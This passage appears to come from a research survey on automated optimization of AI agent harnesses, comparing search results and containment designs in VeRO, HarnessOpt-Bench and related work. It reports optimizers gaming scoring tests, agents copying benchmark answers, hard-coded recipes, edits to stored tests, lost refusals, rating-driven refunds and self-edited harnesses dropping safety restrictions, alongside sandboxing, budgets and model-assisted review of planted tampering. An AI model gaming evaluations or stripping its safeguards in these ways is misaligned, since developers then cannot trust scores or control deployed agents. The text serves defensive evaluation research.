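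A third search rewarded unsafe answers. Its best agent gave them 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst seed. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe agents are easier to find than safe ones, but the 4.8-point difference is within the margin of error, and the seed's rate was already so high that there was little room to increase it.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new agent must pass before it makes the next change. AgentBreeder shows that an optimizer can learn to exploit a test that influences selection, so a developer also needs safety and helpfulness tests that the search never uses.

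### Limits in VeRO and HarnessOpt-Bench

VeRO places a layer of software between the optimizer and everything it works with. Rules on file paths stop the optimizer from editing the scoring code or the correct answers. The optimizer can read data only through a viewer that blocks the test set, and it can run the agent only through a program that stops accepting requests when the budget runs out. A person can also use VeRO's saved versions to find out when each line appeared.

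HarnessOpt-Bench runs the optimizer in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the test data, the login details for model providers or the program that enforces the budget. The optimizer therefore has no test answers to read, even if it ignores its instructions. A trusted server runs each candidate in a new sandbox. All model calls go through a gateway that allows only approved models and stops calls that exceed the budget. The server runs the test set only after the optimizer has submitted its final harness.

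This arrangement also makes some suspicious-looking edits harmless. In 44 of the 80 main searches, Ursekar and colleagues found edits to tests stored with the harness. Programmers change such tests for good reasons, and these edits could not affect the score because the scoring code was stored elsewhere.

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed building blocks | New tools and untested code | Harmful combinations of permitted blocks |
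| Protected files | Edits to scoring code, answers and records | Exploiting a fault in the scoring code |
| Pinned model | A higher score from a stronger model | More calls to the same model |
| Budgets enforced outside the agent | Extra evaluations and unlimited spending | Expensive designs within the budget |
| Isolated runs | Leftover files that affect later runs, and damage to other systems | Anything permitted within one run |
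| Hidden test data | Copying test answers or selecting by test score | Tricks that work on the whole benchmark |

VeRO's budget counts only evaluations. HarnessOpt-Bench also caps the tokens used by the target agent's model, but not those used by the optimizer. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that VeRO doesn't stop an optimizer from finding answers in public copies of a benchmark and storing them.

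Ursekar and colleagues describe HarnessOpt-Bench as "hack-resistant, not hackproof", because repeated feedback from a fixed evaluation can reward tricks that work only on that evaluation. The ALFWorld harnesses with hard-coded recipes were an extreme case. They suggest varying the cases, tools and scoring code from run to run, which would break recipes that depend on fixed details.

### Restricting edits or restricting the environment

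Restricting either the edits or the environment can stop the example agent from downloading the answers. A prompt optimizer can't write the download code, and the download fails in a sandbox without network access. Limits on access and spending are more reliable when the environment enforces them, because they then apply to every edit, including ones nobody foresaw. A ban on code edits protects much less if the seed agent already has a shell and a network connection.

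Edit limits rule out good designs along with bad ones. In VeRO, this did the most harm on tasks with many tool calls, while Grammar Search's tie with ADAS suggests that it may do little harm on questions without tools. Environment limits leave the design of the program open, but they have drawbacks too. An agent that needs live web pages can't work offline, and a budget can end a search early. Ursekar and colleagues report that 55 of 100 searches used up their allowance of development or validation runs.

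Neither restriction would have prevented AFlow's loss of refusals. The workflow generated several answers and chose one, which almost any library of blocks permits, and it did nothing that a sandbox would block. The restrictions wouldn't prevent the refund problem either, because a customer-service agent needs permission to issue refunds. The environment can cap the amount or require a person's approval, but it can't distinguish a deserved refund from one given to get a good rating. Only tests of the agent's behaviour can detect these changes, and the search score doesn't include such tests.

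The two restrictions also have different consequences in deployment. If the search changes only prompts, the deployed agent has the same tools as before. A code search may produce a harness containing a network call that failed harmlessly in the sandbox but works once the agent has real access. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing the code before use and keeping safeguards outside the harness in deployment as well. It warns that an agent that edits its own harness may remove safety restrictions written there.

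Such a review is easiest for fixed blocks, since people have already checked each block and need only read the sequence. A prompt is also quick to read, though its effects are hard to predict. Code takes longer to review but can still be manageable. In VeRO's three searches on TerminalBench-2, the final changes to the agent were 31, 81 and 160 lines long. The 81-line change came with another 294 lines of analysis scripts, and a reviewer would also have to confirm that the agent never ran them.

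Models can help people review longer changes. In the planted-edit test, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4% of edits correctly when given the lines to check. When it had to find the lines itself, it located 84.2% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless edits paired with the planted ones. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering at about a twentieth of the cost. A model can therefore direct a person to suspicious lines, but even Opus 5 would miss about one planted edit in six, so a model's approval alone doesn't justify giving a harness real credentials.
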